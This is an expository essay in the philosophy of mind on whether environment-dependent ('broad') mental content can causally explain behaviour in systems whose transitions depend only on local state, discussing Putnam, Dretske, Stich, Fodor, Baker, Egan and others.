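# How Environment-Dependent Content Can Explain the Behaviour of Systems That Respond Only to Local State

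## Broad content and machines that respond only to local state

People explain one another's behaviour by citing what they believe and want. Lilian reaches for a glass because she believes there is water in it; traders sell because they expect the price of oil to fall. Psychologists and economists build theories out of such explanations, and most people extend them without much thought to computers, whose internal states also stand for things, such as bank balances or the positions of chess pieces. Philosophers call what a state represents its *content*, and philosophers of mind have long disputed whether content can explain behaviour. Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on the surroundings and history of the person or machine in that state. Yet a brain or a computer moves from one state to the next according to what is physically inside it, which does not include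 its surroundings or history.

Content is different from its *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the difference with someone who believes that water is liquid at room temperature. The content is what she believes, namely that one particular substance has a particular property in particular conditions, and her belief is true if the world is that way. Its vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in a brain, which has a location and a duration but is not true or false. In a computer, the vehicle might be a string of bits in memory.

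### Twin Earth and broad content

The best-known argument that a vehicle does not settle its own content is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Imagine Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and an English speaker called Oscar. Now imagine a second planet, Twin Earth, which matches Earth molecule for molecule except that wherever Earth has H2O, Twin Earth has a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. Twin Oscar is Oscar's exact duplicate. He says "water is wet" whenever Oscar would. But he has never seen, drunk or discussed H2O, so Putnam concluded that his word "water" refers to XYZ. Later writers carried the point over from words to thoughts: Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar believes something else, about XYZ. Their insides are the same and their contents differ. (The example has a well-known blemish, since human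 bodies consist largely of water. Putnam's other cases, such as one that switches aluminium and molybdenum, do without it.)

Content that can differ between physical duplicates in this way is *broad*. *Narrow* content, if there is any, is content that all physical duplicates must share. *Externalism* is the view that at least some content is broad. Tyler Burge argued for it by describing a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, unaware that arthritis affects only joints. If the patient were the same internally but lived in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments generally, then on Burge's account he would have a different belief, one that could be true. If Burge is right, broad content includes not only thoughts about substances but also thoughts about such things as sofas and contracts.

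Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned with concepts like *witch* and *phlogiston*, which correspond to nothing in the world, and that these concepts partly explain what those people did. Since their environment contained neither witches nor phlogiston, he suspects that the explanatory content was narrow. But externalism is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, and anyone who holds it faces the puzzle about explanation.

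### The transition rule

The other half of the puzzle comes from how computing systems work. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its present condition and the symbol on that square determine what it prints, whether it shifts the tape, and which condition it goes into next. In modern notation this is a function from pairs (state, symbol) to triples (new symbol, direction of movement, new state), and a complete machine is a finite table of such entries.

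One such table, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, adds two numbers. A block of n + 1 strokes stands for the number n, so the input for 3 + 4 is a block of four strokes, a gap, and a block of five. The machine erases the first stroke, fills the gap, and erases one more stroke, leaving eight strokes, which stand for 7. If a different user lets a block of n strokes stand for n, the same run takes 4 and 5 to 8, and the machine computes "add, then subtract one". The content varies with a user's convention here and with the local chemistry in Putnam's case, but in both cases the vehicle and its transitions stay the same.

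The general form of the rule is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the system's *local state* at time t, meaning everything physically present in it, and $x_t$ is its present input. There are two arguments, and neither is the system's environment or its past. Suppose two systems obey the same f, are in the same state now, and receive the same inputs from now on. Then their next states are the same, hence the states after that, and so on for as long as the inputs match. It makes no difference that one of them is on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, or that one learned its habits over twenty years and the other came together by accident last Tuesday.

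None of this makes the environment idle. It supplies the inputs, and earlier inputs left the present state as it is, which one can see by writing the rule out one step further back:

$$s_{t+1} = f(f(s_{t-1}, x_{t-1}), x_t)$$

The environment and the past therefore affect the system only through what they deliver to it or leave behind in it. If the system has a random element, f gives probabilities for the next state, but the surroundings are still not among its arguments. The rule also assumes little about brains. If "state" covers everything physically present in the system, the rule requires only that nothing acts on the system except across its boundary.

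Jerry Fodor's early work applied this picture to thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind* interprets him as holding that the mind contains a symbol, WATER, which could denote H2O or XYZ, and that mental computation operates on the symbol in the same way whichever it denotes.

### The coin in the vending machine

Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with a vending machine, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) retells. The machine accepts any disc of the right weight and width. A genuine quarter must also come from a United States mint, but a good enough counterfeit matches it in every physical respect without having that origin. The example has two variables, the disc's shape (short for its weight and width) and its origin, and one output, whether the machine accepts the disc.

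| Shape | Origin | Example | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | mint | ordinary quarter | yes |
| right | elsewhere | good counterfeit | yes |
| wrong | mint | quarter flattened by a train | no |
| wrong | elsewhere | button | no |

The output depends only on the first column, shape, and not on the second, origin, so accept = g(shape). In practice nobody notices this, because nearly every disc of the right shape did come from a mint, and the machine's builders relied on that fact. Anyone who predicted "it will accept the coin, because it's a quarter" would almost always be right.

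The example is meant to raise a worry about thought. The disc corresponds to the vehicle, its origin to whatever external facts give the vehicle its content, and its acceptance to behaviour. If people work like vending machines in this respect, then a belief has its effects because of its neural make-up, and what it is about is just another fact about where it came from. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) quotes a passage in which Dretske also expresses the worry using a brick. On this picture, the fact that a person's inner states are beliefs and desires is as irrelevant to what the person does as a brick's having come from Hoboken is to why it broke the window. Dretske did not accept this picture, and he thought a theory of content had to show what was wrong with it.

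I don't think it matters much to the comparison that a coin enters the machine from outside, whereas a belief is already in the believer. The machine's transition rule includes inputs and states, but not the origin of either.

### Causes, properties and screening off

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that beliefs, taken as events in the brain, cause behaviour. The dispute is about which of their properties are relevant to causing it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze is both a loud noise and an emission of a virus. If these are the same event, the loud noise causes Bob's cold, but its loudness plays no part in causing it.

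Some writers keep "efficacy" for events and speak of the "relevance" of their properties. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit apply both words to properties, which suits the question about content better. A property is *causally efficacious* when the effect comes about in virtue of it. It is *causally relevant* when it belongs in a correct causal explanation of the effect, and Jackson and Pettit think a property can be relevant in this sense without being efficacious. *Explanatory relevance* is wider still, since some explanations are not causal. For example, a disc is a counterfeit because it did not come from the mint, which is a good explanation but describes no process in the disc or the machine. Some philosophers have concluded that explanations by content were never causal either. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that Dretske disagreed and required the explanatory relevance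 of meaning to be causal relevance.

Whether a property of a cause is relevant also depends on which feature of the effect is being explained. When a square paperweight falls into soft clay, its shape explains the outline of the dent and its mass explains the depth. In another of Dretske's examples, a soprano shatters a glass with a high note. The glass would have broken just the same if her words had been gibberish, so their meaning is irrelevant to the shattering, though it may well matter to whether the audience weeps.

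Asking whether an effect would have occurred without a property is too weak a test of the property's relevance, because irrelevant properties can pass it. A fire melts wax by its heat, but fires that give off heat reliably give off smoke, so it can be true that the wax would not have melted without the smoke. The coin's origin can pass the test in the same way. If this disc had not come from the mint, it would quite possibly never have had a quarter's shape, and the machine would have rejected it.

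A stricter test holds the rival property fixed. X *screens off* Y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had X occurred without Y. Shape screens off origin from acceptance, as the counterfeit demonstrates. Origin does not screen off shape, because the flattened quarter has the origin without the shape and the machine rejects it. (Philosophers of science now prefer to state such tests in terms of *interventions*, changes to one variable that affect the outcome only by way of that variable.)

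Philosophers disagree about whether being screened off makes a property causally irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer considered a man, called Gus in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, who decides to turn on a light and flips the switch. They conceded that the physical properties of Gus's decision screen off its mental ones, since the same brain event would have moved his finger whatever its mental properties. But they thought it equally true that Gus would have flipped the switch if his decision had been physically somewhat different but still a decision to turn on the light. If being screened off made a property irrelevant, the physical properties would be irrelevant too, which few people want to say. Louise Antony replied that LePore and Loewer were not entitled to this symmetry, because they were defending Donald Davidson's view that no strict laws govern mental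 properties. If that view is right, she argued, we cannot say what a decision would cause without its actual physical properties.

The coin case has no such symmetry, because a coin's origin has no effect by itself. So much depends on whether the content of a belief is more like the origin of a coin or more like what Gus decided to do.

### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The problem can now take the form of three claims.

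1. What a state represents helps to explain, causally, what the system does.
2. What a state represents depends partly on the system's environment or history.
3. Only the system's local state and present input drive its transitions.

There is a good case for each claim. In an example from PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation*, someone puts a bucket over a fire because she believes the water in it is frozen. If she had believed it was steaming hot, she would have left it alone, so the content of her belief seems to matter to what she does. Twin Earth supports the claim that content is broad. The claim about transitions comes close to describing what it is to be a physical system with a boundary.

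However, the bucket example cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of its vehicle, the internal state that carries it, because someone who believes the water is frozen and someone who believes it is steaming differ in both. Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in content but not in vehicle, and they make the same movements when they reach for the glass.

The three claims contradict one another only with a further premise, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Local Causation. It holds that a property of a cause is causally relevant only if it is intrinsic to the cause, meaning that it does not depend on anything outside the cause. Together with externalism, this premise implies that the broad content of a belief is not causally relevant to anything. But Local Causation restricts what a causal explanation may cite, which goes beyond the transition rule's list of the arguments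 f takes. One can therefore accept the rule and still ask for a reason to accept the restriction.

Philosophers have rejected different claims in the set. Stephen Stich used an argument from duplicates to conclude that content has no place in a scientific psychology, while Fodor used a similar argument to conclude that psychology needs narrow content. Others reject Local Causation. Lalor's example is Thrifty Theo, who wants charcoal briquettes but could not tell them from other fuel. Theo finds a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer certifies. On Lalor's view, the desire's power to cause that purchase rests partly on the dealer and the phone book, which are ordinary physical things outside Theo's head. A defender of Local Causation will answer that the phone book affects Theo's movements only once he has looked at it.

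### The exclusion problem

A more famous argument, the *exclusion problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from different premises, and the two are easily confused. Jaegwon Kim did most to develop it. It starts from the premise that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Unless effects routinely have two independent sufficient causes, any mental property distinct from a brain state's physical properties has no physical effects. The argument doesn't depend on externalism, so it threatens pain as much as belief, and it would threaten narrow content too. It also applies to every property that different physical arrangements can realise, including those of biology and geology.

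In the vending machine, the exclusion problem would be a worry about shape. Discs of several different alloys can have the right weight and width, so a metaphysician could argue that the exact arrangement of atoms in this disc is the whole cause of the machine's response and that its width contributes nothing. Most people will feel that this argument is wrong, even if they can't say why. The worry about origin is different, because the arrangement of atoms guarantees the disc's width but not that it came from a mint.

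For the same reason, some replies to the exclusion problem do not carry over to broad content. One reply identifies each mental property with a physical property of the brain, but broad content cannot be a property of the brain alone if two identical brains can differ in it. Sydney Shoemaker replies that the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of those of the physical property that realises it, so the two are no more rival causes than a brick and a part of that brick are. His reply requires a local property that is sufficient for the mental property, and Oscar's brain state is not sufficient for a belief about water. Narrow content, by contrast, would meet the demand that content be local but would leave the exclusion problem unsolved.

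## The argument from physical duplicates

Stephen Stich and Jerry Fodor both argued that a scientific psychology should ignore differences between physical duplicates. If two duplicates do the same things, then whatever differs between them seems unable to explain what either of them does. But it is hard to say what counts as doing the same things. Fodor changed his answer, and much of the criticism concerns this question.

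### Stich's replicas

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) imagined a technology that copies people atom for atom and stated a *principle of psychological autonomy*, according to which a theory that explains behaviour may use only those properties that a person shares with every such replica. These properties must *supervene* on the person's current, internal physical properties, meaning that no two people can differ in them without some present physical difference inside their bodies. The principle therefore excludes a person's history and surroundings.

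The principle looks harmless at first. Someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television remembers them, whereas a week-old replica of that person only seems to remember them, but both will tell the same stories. Similarly, a student, Jones, writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, or he may have picked it up from someone who was guessing, in which case he has a true belief but no knowledge. He writes the same answer either way, so a psychologist needs only the belief to explain it. Stich reported that he had yet to meet a psychologist who did not find the principle obvious.

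But a similar argument applies to belief. Stich added the premise that if one person's belief is true and another's is false, they do not have the same belief. Suppose Stich has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem and believes that he has, and somebody makes a replica of him. The replica believes that he himself has tasted one, but he is wrong, because he has never tasted anything. Their beliefs therefore differ, although the two men share every property that the autonomy principle lets a psychologist cite. So believing one has tasted the wine cannot be one of the properties that explain why each of them answers "Yes, I have".

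Other cases concern place and time, other people, and kinds of stuff. A man who is frozen this afternoon and thawed in Iceland a century later may be the same atom for atom, yet his belief that there are strawberry farms nearby has become false. In the case closest to Putnam's, an ancestor of Stich's hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water. Lizards don't dissolve in water, but some do dissolve in XYZ, so his duplicate on Twin Earth, who has heard the same story, believes something true.

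The premise about truth is open to doubt, and Stich conceded in an appendix that ordinary usage does not support it. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, we can say that they have the same belief or that they have different ones. Stich based the premise on theories that treat a belief as a relation to something like a proposition, which is true or false whoever believes it. Anyone who rejects those theories can answer the wine case, and perhaps the freezer case, by attributing the difference in truth to the words "I" and "nearby". That answer does not work for the lizard case, which contains no such word.

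A defender of belief might also try to split each broad belief into an inner belief, which replicas share, and a relation to the outside world. Stich granted that some split must exist, since a person's internal state and environment together determine what the person believes, but he doubted that the inner part would be a belief. The replicas' beliefs differ in truth because they are about different things, so what the replicas share does not seem to be about anything in particular, or to be true or false.

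So far the argument takes autonomy for granted. Stich argued for it in a 1983 book, using the *replacement argument*. If a replica replaced a person, it would go on behaving as the person would have. If psychology aims to explain behaviour, it can therefore ignore any property that the original and the replica do not share. But the replica can't sell the original's car, because the replica doesn't own it. Stich therefore restricted the argument to behaviour described without reference to history or surroundings, and a psychologist who wants to explain the selling of cars need not accept the restriction.

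### The formality condition

Fodor reached a similar position by thinking about computers. In his 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism", which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, he separates two doctrines. According to the representational theory of mind, to have a thought is to stand in some relation to an inner representation. The computational theory adds that mental processes respond only to the form of these representations, roughly their shape or syntax, and not to their truth, reference or meaning. Fodor called this the *formality condition*. He admitted that he could not define "formal" exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the semantic properties it excludes.

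Fodor pictured a Turing machine with sense organs, which write marks on its tape according to the energy that reaches them. If a demon at a typewriter produced the same marks to deceive it, the machine would behave in exactly the same way. He also gave a real example, Terry Winograd's program of about 1971, which could arrange imaginary blocks to order, report where they were and discuss its plans in something close to English. The programmer had given the machine's memory the states it would have had if the blocks were real, and Fodor described the result as a computer that dreams it is a robot.

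Fodor still wanted to explain behaviour by thoughts. How Oedipus acts towards Jocasta depends on how he represents her. He courts her if he thinks of her as "Jocasta", but acts very differently if he thinks of her as "my mother", although both descriptions pick out the same woman. Fodor hoped that content and form would correspond closely enough for a psychologist to use both. Thoughts with different contents would then have different forms, and a difference in form can affect what happens. He found it hard to see how two representations could differ in their causal role without differing in form.

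Fodor already knew of exceptions. Two people who each think "I'm ill" have the same words running through their heads, but one may be right and the other wrong. If there were two lakes called Lake Erie, thoughts about them would raise the same difficulty. He proposed keeping two ways of sorting thoughts, one formal and one partly semantic, and using the formal one to explain behaviour.

A computer satisfies the formality condition by construction, and it is a fairly plausible hypothesis that brains satisfy it too. But the condition concerns what mental *processes* respond to. Concluding that psychologists should sort mental states in the same way requires a further step, which Fodor tried to supply in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

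### Classifying by causal powers

Fodor argued there that sciences sort things by what they can do. As an example of sorting them another way, he called every particle in the universe an *H-particle* whenever a certain dime of his is heads up, and a *T-particle* whenever it is tails up. Turning over the dime changes every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists should ignore this change because it makes no difference to what the particles do. He thought that a psychologist who distinguished Oscar's thoughts from Twin Oscar's because of their local liquids would be making the same mistake as a physicist who distinguished H-particles from T-particles.

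To compare what two things can do, one has to put them in the same situation. Fodor's example compares two people's biceps. Yours and mine are equally strong if, in any situation, we can lift the same objects. If you lifted a chair while I struggled with one nailed to the floor, that wouldn't show that yours are stronger. Critics call this the *cross-context test*: two things differ in causal powers exactly when there is some context in which their effects would differ. Oscar and Twin Oscar would both say "bring me water" on Earth, receive H2O and drink it, and they would both drink XYZ on Twin Earth.

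With the test in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Sciences sort states by their causal powers.
2. Two states have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in the same contexts.
3. The mental states of duplicates would have the same effects in the same contexts.
4. The mental states of duplicates can differ in broad content.
5. So a scientific psychology does not sort mental states by their broad content.

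Premise 3 rested on the general principle that causal powers supervene on local microstructure. Fodor defended the principle by arguing that if Oscar's surroundings could change the causal powers of his mental states without changing his brain, some mechanism would have to let the surroundings affect those powers while bypassing his nervous system, and that no such mechanism exists.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, rejects the principle and thinks that this defence misreads Fodor's opponents. They hold that a theory may classify mental states partly by reference to the liquid in the lakes, not that this liquid *causes* a difference between the twins' minds. Tyler Burge had already made this distinction, arguing that causation is local but that the way we classify its effects need not be.

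Another obvious objection to premise 3 is that the twins do different things, since Oscar asks for water and Twin Oscar asks for XYZ. Fodor replied that this would prove too much. The twins' brain states also cause these requests, so neurologists would have to put identical brains in different categories according to what fills the local rivers. Egan answers with two physically identical telephone answering machines that produce the same sounds. One greets callers with "I love you", and the other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and announces "Isle of View". A linguist can correctly count two messages while an engineer correctly counts one type of machine. So the twins' behaviour may differ in kind even if their brain states don't.

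However, Egan uses the same point against Burge's side. If different behaviour does not imply different brain states, it does not imply different mental states either. Burge's side still has to show that a difference between the twins' minds explains their different requests better than a difference between their surroundings does. In the case of the answering machines, the surroundings explain the difference in behaviour. Egan thinks the defect of H-particles is that they aren't useful in physics, not that they depend on something outside themselves. Whether broad content is useful in psychology is therefore a question about psychology, and the dime example can't settle it.

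### Why Fodor changed the test

Fodor returned to the objection in "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991) and conceded a good deal, as Baker (1994) quotes in *Content and Context*. Suppose that Twin Oscar has just arrived on Earth and says "bring me water". Someone brings him H2O, but that is not what he asked for, since his word still refers to the liquid he grew up with. Likewise, if Oscar is on Twin Earth, he still asks for H2O. So wherever the two of them are, even in the same context, only Oscar's utterance is a request for water. By the cross-context test, then, their mental states have different causal powers, and premise 3 is false.

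Fodor could have refused to describe the utterances in this way. Instead he accepted the description and added another test, which he stated by means of a schema. A cause C1 has the property CP1 and produces an effect E1 with the property EP1, while a cause C2 has CP2 and produces E2 with EP2:

$$C_1\,(CP_1) \rightarrow E_1\,(EP_1) \qquad C_2\,(CP_2) \rightarrow E_2\,(EP_2)$$

The difference between the causes is *responsible* for the difference between the effects if exchanging the cause properties would exchange the effect properties. That is, if C1 had had CP2 instead of CP1, E1 would have had EP2 instead of EP1, and likewise for C2 and E2. Fodor accepted that the twins' thoughts meet this condition. But he held that a responsible difference is a difference in *causal power* only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes which differ in this way have effects which differ in that way.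 (A conceptual truth is one that holds in virtue of the concepts involved, such as that bachelors are unmarried.)

We can know without empirical evidence that thoughts about water lead to requests for water and thoughts about XYZ lead to requests for XYZ, because part of what makes an utterance a request for water is that it comes from a thought about water. By contrast, we would need evidence to find out whether thinking about topology gives people headaches.

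Stich found a way round the test. Suppose that water is George Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to requests for water, so a difference in content seems to pass the test once we redescribe it this way. Fodor therefore added that, for any further property B, it must not be a conceptual truth that if water requests have B, then a thought about water produces behaviour that has B. Let B be the property of concerning Bush's favourite drink. The conditional is then a conceptual truth, because a thought about water guarantees a water request, and by the "if" clause that request has B. The redescribed difference therefore fails the amended test. By contrast, "if headaches are painful, then thinking about topology produces a painful state" is not a conceptual truth, since thinking about topology might not cause headaches. Baker notes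 that Fodor never wrote out the amended test in full, and her formulation of it involves some guesswork.

Fodor also allowed that a property might fail the test for one effect and pass it for another. So to keep broad content out of psychology altogether, he needs it to fail for every effect psychologists might want to explain.

### A prize for naming a stone

Baker's counterexample involves a different sort of effect. The English word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community in which the word that sounds like "jade" covers only jadeite. A lives in the English-speaking community and B in the other. They are physical duplicates, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each goes on a quiz show, is asked to identify a green stone that is in fact nephrite, and says "The stone is jade". A's answer is right, the audience cheers, and she goes home rich,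 while B's answer is wrong, the audience groans, and she goes back to a dreary job.

The schema now has these instances:

| | Twin Earth | Planets | Jade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP1 | thought about water | being a planet | belief true of jadeite or nephrite |
| CP2 | thought about XYZ | not being a planet | belief true of jadeite only |
| EP1 | request for water | elliptical orbit | winning answer |
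| EP2 | request for XYZ | some other path | losing answer |
| Conceptual truth? | yes | no | no, according to Baker |

A belief about minerals has no conceptual connection to winning something, since A's answer would have won nothing if someone had shown her the same stone in a shop. Baker concludes that broad content passes Fodor's own test, so she rejects the claim that differences in broad content make no difference to causal powers. If Fodor insists on a stricter sense of "causal power", she will instead reject premise 1 and say that properties can be causally explanatory without being causal powers in that sense. She also expects the objection that psychologists don't study winning answers, and replies that some might, for instance when a bright child keeps giving wrong answers.

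The prize may depend less on the contestant's belief than the case suggests. A third contestant might have grown up in B's community, moved to A's yesterday, and heard nothing about the difference in usage. Her belief would still be about jadeite alone. If she said "The stone is jade", the host would take it for ordinary English, and she would win. The sounds she makes and how the host judges them therefore screen off the content of her belief from the prize.

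Baker considers two ways out. One is to define a winning answer as a correct one, whatever the judges think, so that the newcomer only appeared to win. But a belief that a stone is jadeite or nephrite is bound to be correct if the stone is nephrite. This connection again looks conceptual, with one contingent fact added, much as in the case of Bush's favourite drink. The other way out is to imagine an international contest in which expert translators establish what each contestant means. Content does then affect who wins. Yet if two contestants are duplicates and make the same sounds, the translators must learn where each comes from using something else, such as a passport. A contestant's origin then affects the result through the judges but makes no difference to what she does.

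Other critics object to the test itself. Christensen (1992), in *Causal powers and conceptual connections*, argues that Fodor relied on inconsistent readings of his condition, and that no consistent reading gives the results he wanted. A reading could easily shift, because whether a property passes the test depends heavily on how one describes its effect. Astronomers discovered that planets move in ellipses, but it is close to a conceptual truth that planets orbit stars. If being a planet can pass the test on the basis of its most favourable effect, broad content should be allowed to pass in the same way.

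Anthony Dardis agrees with Fodor that, because the connection is conceptual, thoughts about water and thoughts about XYZ are not *different* causal powers with respect to requests and other behaviour described by its content. But he argues that, for the same reason, they are not causal powers at all with respect to such behaviour, which undermines the step to narrow content. If the conceptual connection prevents a thought about water from explaining a request for water, it also seems to prevent a narrow thought about "watery stuff" from explaining a request for watery stuff.

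### Planets, hearts and rocks

Fodor never denied that sciences use relational properties. A lump of rock is a planet only if it orbits a star, so two lumps could be identical down to their molecules and differ in whether they are planets. Being a planet nevertheless affects the path of a rock, and hence what the rock can bump into. Baker points out that this does not fit with his principle about microstructure. The following claims can't all be true:

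- Things that differ in causal powers must differ in microstructure.
- A planet and a non-planet differ in causal powers.
- A planet and a non-planet can have the same microstructure.

Baker recommends giving up the principle that causal powers supervene on microstructure. This would remove the main reason for expecting the twins' mental states to have the same powers. When she sent Fodor an earlier version of this objection, he denied being inconsistent but did not say which claim he would drop. *The good, the bad, and the irrational* makes the related charge that the ideas behind Fodor's premises conflict, so nobody can use them to defend broad content for everyday purposes and narrow content for science.

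The cross-context test has the same problem. The non-planet, if moved into the planet's position, would orbit the star and so have all the planet's effects. By that standard, being a planet makes no difference to a rock's causal powers, and neither does any other relational property. Baker tried other readings of the test and found none that admits planets and excludes broad content. Burge objected with a biological case, which Crawford (2003) retells in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*. Two organs are intrinsically indistinguishable, but one pumps blood and the other pumps digestive waste. If a surgeon exchanged them, each would do the other's job, so the test puts them in one category. But biologists would call only one of them a heart, because they are interested in what an organ does in its normal surroundings.

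In *Individualism and the Cross Contexts Test* (1997), Barrett defends the test against critics who complained that it dismisses relational properties that sciences use and ignores the exceptions that laws outside basic physics allow. Barrett refines the test to meet both complaints while keeping it fit for Fodor's purpose. But any such repair also has to deal with Fodor's own concession, which arose from the description of Oscar's request and had nothing to do with planets or hearts.

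Egan adds examples from geology and biology. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by its origin. If a group of animals evolved that matched the extinct pterodactyl in everything except ancestry, biologists would count them as a new species. These cases are good evidence that sciences don't sort things only by what is inside them, but weaker evidence that origins affect what a thing does next. A rock's origin explains how it came to be there, but once a geologist knows its present structure, knowing its origin may not help her predict how it will crack.

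A planet and its duplicate can be in the same local state and still move differently, because the star's pull is acting on the planet now and is therefore part of the present input $x_t$ in the transition rule. This gives little help to broad content. Oscar and Twin Oscar also share a local state, but their inputs lead to the same movements as long as H2O and XYZ look, taste and quench thirst alike.

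Crawford makes a similar point by comparing being a planet with being a planet *of the Sun*. If an exact duplicate replaced the Sun, the Earth would follow the same ellipse, and no law of astronomy refers to the Sun in particular. Likewise, Roxanne, who adores Elvis Presley, will ask for an autograph from anyone who looks like Elvis, including an impersonator, and will walk past Elvis himself if he is in disguise. A psychological law about her should therefore refer to the appearance of the person in front of her rather than his identity. Such a law still relates her to something outside her head. Crawford thus rejects Fodor's principle about microstructure but accepts his verdict on Twin Earth, that the difference between thinking about H2O and thinking about XYZ does not affect causal powers. On Crawford's account, Fodor saw that a few relational properties make no difference to causal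 powers and wrongly inferred that none do.

### Whether behaviour varies with content alone

One can also argue against broad content without a general theory of causal powers, by considering whether a person's behaviour would ever change if the relational properties of their mental states varied while the intrinsic properties stayed fixed. In *Why broad content can't influence behaviour*, Gaukroger (2017) considers four replies according to which it sometimes would, and argues that all of them fail. Gaukroger also argues that knowing the relational properties of mental states is less useful for predicting behaviour than knowing their intrinsic properties together with the context.

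Twin Oscar is visiting Earth. He is thirsty and wants XYZ, which Earth does not have. Someone who went by the content of his desire alone might expect him to go without, but someone who knew his inner state, and knew that a glass of H2O would look to him like what he wanted, would expect him to drink it.

Gaukroger's comparison is hard to answer as far as it goes, but it does not remove the environment from the explanation. "Context" includes everything in the surroundings that will affect the person later, so the comparison only moves the environment from the description of the mental state to the description of the circumstances. The comparison also favours a predictor who knows the intrinsic properties of somebody's mental states, which people seldom do. Oscar's friends know nothing about his neurons, but they can still tell that he is about to go to the kitchen because they know he thinks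 there is water in the fridge.

Admittedly, his friends would do just as well if they did not know which liquid he had in mind. Crawford observes that ordinary psychology groups Oscar and Twin Oscar together for this sort of reason, not because their brains are identical. Any two thirsty people will drink what looks like water, however different their brains. Egan also thinks that psychology will most likely treat the twins alike, although she rejects Fodor's argument that it must. She borrows an example from Brian Loar, in which someone finds a diary that may come from Earth or from Twin Earth. One entry reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough". The reader understands why the diarist stayed out of the sea, and learning which planet she lived on would not improve the explanation. But the explanation depends on her having believed *something* about the sea that day, and we cannot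 learn from the duplicates how to describe that belief.

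## Replacing broad content with syntax, narrow content or mathematical function

People who accept the argument from duplicates still have to explain why the diarist stayed out of the sea, and their explanation must cite something that a duplicate of her would share. Stich proposed the syntax of her mental states, Fodor a narrow kind of content, and Egan the mathematical functions that her brain computes. They also disagree about what ordinary talk of content is still useful for.

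### Stich's syntactic theory

Stich set out his alternative to content in his 1983 book. He restates it and compares it with Fodor's in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011), a 1991 essay reprinted in his collected papers. A psychologist following Stich's method begins with a set of abstract formulas, like those of a logical language. She then supposes that, for each person, types of brain state can be paired with formulas so that the causal relations among the states match the formal relations among the formulas. She states her laws in terms of the formulas. For example, someone who has the belief states paired with "if P then Q" and "P" will tend to acquire the one paired with "Q", whatever P and Q are about. The pairing can vary from person to person, so two people can share a syntactic state even if their brains are quite different.

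Stich, following Michael Devitt, warns against imagining the formulas written somewhere in the head. A brain state has its syntax because of how it interacts with other things, not because of its shape. Two states have the same *skinny* syntax if they interact with other mental states in the same way. To have the same *fat* syntax, they must also have the same causal links with stimuli and behaviour. Stich prefers fat syntax, but duplicates share both kinds.

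Stich thought that whether we say a state has a certain content depends on the setting where the question comes up, so competent speakers will confidently say yes in one setting and no in another. He concluded that content is too unstable for science, though not that beliefs don't exist or that people should stop talking about them. He also thought the cognitive psychologists of the 1970s were already doing without content, because the laws they proposed were really about syntax.

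One of Stich's own examples shows a problem with his theory. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, would have believed that there was a fat cat in the room if someone she trusted had told her so, and so would Stich. But many sights and sounds would also give Stich this belief and could not have given it to Keller, so their belief states differ in fat syntax. Suppose each is expecting a visitor who is allergic to cats. Both will warn the visitor, and the obvious explanation is that both believe there is a cat in the room. A psychologist who uses only fat syntax has to explain the two warnings by different laws. Skinny syntax might classify Keller's and Stich's belief states as the same, but, as Stich points out, it still classifies people's states as different when they draw different inferences from the same belief.

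Stich also acknowledged that his theory, like Fodor's, fits minds that work on sentence-like states. He did not expect either theory to fit connectionist models, which are networks of simple units.

### Narrow content as a function

Fodor wanted psychology to keep most of the generalisations people already make about beliefs and desires. In *Psychosemantics* he therefore defined the narrow content of a thought as a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a context and returns a broad content:

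$$N : \text{contexts} \rightarrow \text{broad contents}$$

The context includes the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the thought, and not only where she is now.

Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar each look at a beaker and have a thought they would express by saying "That beaker contains water". The table adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Context | Broad content | Beaker holds H2O | Beaker holds XYZ | Beaker holds sulphuric acid |
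|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | that the beaker contains H2O | true | false | false |
| Twin Earth | that the beaker contains XYZ | false | true | false |

Each row gives a broad content, which determines the conditions under which the thought is true. The narrow content is the whole table extended to every other possible context, which makes it a function from contexts to broad contents. Oscar and Twin Oscar share this function but are in different contexts, so their thoughts have different broad contents. On this account, an ordinary statement about what Oscar believes is still correct, since it reports the value of his function for Earth, but psychological laws use the function itself.

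Narrow content by itself is neither true nor false. Stich had suspected this of whatever replicas share, and Fodor accepted the point, calling his proposal "in a certain sense, a 'no content' account of narrow content".

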